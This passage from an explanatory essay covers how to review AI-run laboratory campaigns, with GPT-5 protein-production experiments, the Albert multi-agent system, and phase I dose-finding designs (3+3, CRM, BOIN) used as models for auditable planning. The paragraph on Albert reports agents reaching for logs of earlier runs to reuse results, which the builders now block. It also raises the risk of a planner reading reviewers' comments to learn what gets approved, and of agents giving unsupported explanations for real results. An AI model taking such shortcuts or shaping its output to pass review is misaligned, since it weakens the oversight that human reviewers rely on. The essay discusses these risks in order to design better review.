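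The team also tried to judge which designs were better. In the first three rounds, another language model, acting as a principal investigator, criticised each design and its justification and gave the design a score. The team used no scores in the next two rounds, which covered 110 plates. In the last round, it graded GPT-5's reasoning against criteria written by human experts. Some of the best mixtures came from designs that the reviewing model had scored low, and costs also fell in the rounds without scoring. But the team changed many other things between rounds besides the scoring method, so the results can't show whether scoring helped. Randomly assigning designs to scored and unscored groups within each round would have been a better test.

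GPT-5 also wrote notebook entries that recorded its analysis, hypotheses and any surprising results. One example entry has headings for the analysis of earlier results, why each reagent was present or absent, and what to try in future. It has no separate heading for predicted results, which a later audit would need.

The notebook nevertheless led to two efforts to improve later experiments. The first came from a complaint that repeats of the same mixture varied too much, with standard deviations above 40% of the mean. The staff changed several stock solutions so that the robots could dispense them more precisely, and the median variation on a plate fell to 17%. If 40% had been typical before, the old process would have needed about 22 repeats to match the precision that the new one achieved with four. The benefit is easy to audit because the team measured the same quantity before and after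 the change.

The second investment, in new reagents, is much harder to assess. GPT-5 kept proposing reagents that the laboratory didn't have, so the team asked it to rank them and bought those they could find. GPT-5 used the new reagents sparingly at first and more in the fourth round, when performance jumped. Several ended up in the best mixtures, and the cheapest mixture cost $422 per gram of protein, 40% less than the previous best published result. But by the fourth round, the team had also improved the DNA and the cell extract, given GPT-5 internet access, and shown it the paper that reported the previous record. These results therefore don't show how much the new reagents contributed. Withholding them from some plates in each round would have provided a comparison.

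A real improvement doesn't confirm the reason given for it. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) warns that an agent can follow a correct protocol and obtain a genuine measurement but still attach an unsupported explanation, which the physical experiment does not expose. Smith and colleagues call GPT-5's explanations of its findings plausible but say that these explanations need further experiments.

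A useful record also includes the experiments that the system decided against. In *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?*, Rowstron and Chadha (2026) describe Albert, which they built at the British research funding agency ARIA. Albert divides the work among language-model agents: a "Theorist" proposes several hypotheses with an experiment for each, a "Director" chooses one to test, and a "Technician" runs the chosen experiment without changing it. When a run fails, a reviewer can often tell from the log whether the proposals, the choice or the execution was at fault. The reviewer can also compare the chosen experiment with the unused proposals, although the greedy choice may not be among them.

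Albert has worked only with simulated instruments so far, but it has already shown two problems with keeping records. When the log gets too long for the language model, another agent compresses older entries into a summary. The reason for an early calibration could be lost by the time the reading that depends on it is due, so the laboratory should store the full log separately. In early tests, agents also looked for the logs of previous runs and tried to use those results instead of rediscovering them. Rowstron and Chadha don't regard this as cheating, since old logs are useful evidence, but they now block access to them. A laboratory might want its planner to read old results, but it should be more careful about letting the planner read reviewers' comments, which would show what kind of argument gets approved.

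### Choosing the next dose

Early cancer trials have faced a similar review problem for decades. A phase I trial gives increasing doses of a drug to small groups of patients to find a dose with an acceptable risk of serious side effects, called *dose-limiting toxicities*. After each group, the investigators decide whether the next patients should get more, less or the same. The usual methods don't plan several groups ahead, so experience with them is evidence of how easily people can follow a rule, but not of how well they judge a later payoff.

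The traditional method is the *3+3 rule*, which anyone can apply by hand. The investigators treat three patients. If none has a dose-limiting toxicity, the next three get a higher dose. If one does, three more patients get the same dose, and the trial moves up only if none of them has a toxicity. If two or more patients at a dose have toxicities, escalation stops and the investigators recommend the dose below. (Many trials add a few more patients at that dose to confirm it.)

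The rule is easy to follow but not very accurate. If the true probability of toxicity at a dose is *p*, the trial moves up from that dose with probability

(1 − *p*)³ + 3*p*(1 − *p*)² × (1 − *p*)³

This is 71% when *p* is 20% and 49% when *p* is 30%. Suppose a trial tests five doses with true toxicity rates of 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 50%, and the investigators want the dose with the 30% rate. The rule recommends that dose only 26% of the time, and 69% of the time it recommends a lower dose or none.

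The *continual reassessment method*, which John O'Quigley, Margaret Pepe and Lloyd Fisher introduced in 1990, uses a statistical model instead. The model assumes a curve that relates dose to toxicity, updates it after each result from all the patients so far, and recommends the dose with a predicted rate closest to the target. A simplified version with three possible curves shows what this asks of a committee:

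| Curve | Low dose | Middle dose | High dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| Moderate | 15% | 30% | 50% |
| Mild | 5% | 15% | 30% |

Three patients take the middle dose and none has a toxicity. If the three curves were equally likely beforehand, the model now predicts a toxicity rate of 24% at the middle dose and 41% at the high dose. The middle dose is closer to the 30% target, so the next patients get the same dose. But if the investigators had started with probabilities of 10%, 30% and 60% for the curves, the predictions would be 19% and 35%, and the next patients would get the high dose.

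The committee sees the same three healthy patients in both cases. To understand why the recommendations differ, it has to know the starting probabilities, which somebody chose before the trial. Statisticians can help by listing the recommendations in advance. With groups of three, each group has four possible results, so the list for the first three groups needs only 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 entries. A committee can read those in an afternoon and ask about any that look strange.

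The *Bayesian optimal interval design*, or BOIN, does the calculation before the trial and gives the committee only a table. By default, it compares the target rate with one that is 40% lower and one that is 40% higher. For a target of 30%, these are 18% and 42%. The limit for moving up is the observed rate that fits 18% and 30% equally well:

ln(0.82 / 0.70) / ln[(0.30 × 0.82) / (0.18 × 0.70)] = 0.236

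The same calculation with 30% and 42% gives a limit of 0.359 for moving down. Between the two limits, the next patients get the same dose. Multiplying each limit by the number of patients turns it into a count:

| Toxicities at the current dose | 3+3 rule | BOIN, target 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | Move up | Move up |
| 1 of 3 | Same dose | Same dose |
| 2 of 3 | Stop, recommend the dose below | Move down |
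| 1 of 6 | Move up | Move up |
| 2 of 6 | Stop, recommend the dose below | Same dose |
| 3 of 6 | Stop, recommend the dose below | Move down |
| 3 of 9 | Not used | Same dose |

The two methods agree on most early decisions. They differ when two of six patients have toxicities, an observed rate of 33%, which is close to the target. The 3+3 rule abandons this dose, while BOIN collects more data on it. BOIN also has a safety rule that permanently closes a dose if its toxicity rate is very probably above the target, for example when all of the first three patients have toxicities.

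Simulation studies generally find that the continual reassessment method and BOIN both choose the right dose more often than the 3+3 rule. BOIN's decisions to raise or lower the dose use only the results at the current dose. This discards some information, but it lets a clinician check each decision without a computer.

Trial teams were slow to adopt more accurate designs. A 2007 review by André Rogatko and colleagues found that only 20 of 1,235 phase I cancer trials followed one of the newer designs from the statistical literature. Part of the reason may be that models are hard to follow, but teams may also have lacked software, statisticians or time. The review can't distinguish between these explanations.

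A laboratory could use the same approach for a look-ahead plan. The planner would do its long calculation before the campaign and issue the follow-up plan as a table, which would be as easy to follow as BOIN even if the planner had calculated ten runs ahead. The difficult review would still be necessary, but only once, before the campaign started. This works best when the results fall into a few classes, as toxicities do.

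### What regulators ask to see in advance

A table is enough for a small dose-finding trial, but larger adaptive trials can change their sample size, drop treatments or alter the share of patients who get each one. The US Food and Drug Administration's 2019 guidance on such trials asks sponsors to specify in advance when they will look at the data and what they may change as a result. When a design is too complicated to analyse with a formula, the sponsor has to estimate its performance by simulation, including the probability that the trial will declare an ineffective drug effective.

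The agency also asks for a few example trials, which follow hypothetical patients through the design to different conclusions. A reviewer can read these one at a time, as with the simulated campaigns, and easily see an absurd decision that an average over thousands of trials can hide.

The International Council for Harmonisation, which coordinates drug regulation across countries, released a draft guideline on adaptive trials, E20, for consultation in June 2025. It also emphasises advance planning and using simulation to understand a design. The draft concentrates on trials meant to confirm that a treatment works, so it offers little guidance on phase I dose-finding.

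Such a report for the calibration example could be very short. It would give the expected information gain, in bits, under the planner's assumptions and under several ways in which they could be wrong:

| Scenario | Calibrate, then precise reading | Two crude readings |
|---|---|---|
| As the planner assumes | 1 | 0.461 |
| The polarity flips between runs 15% of the time | 0.390 | 0.461 |
| The second run has a 30% chance of happening | 0.300 | 0.333 |
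| The crude reading is right only half the time | 1 | 0 |

A reviewer who knows the instrument can tell which row is closest to the truth. But the table is useful only if its scenarios include the likely problems. A planner's developer may prefer to leave those out, so the reviewer should choose some of the scenarios.

Trial rules also cover changes of plan. In a clinical trial, the Toronto researcher's decision to raise the limit from 20 injections to 30 would have been a protocol amendment. The investigators would have had to record when and why they made it, and whether they had already seen any results.
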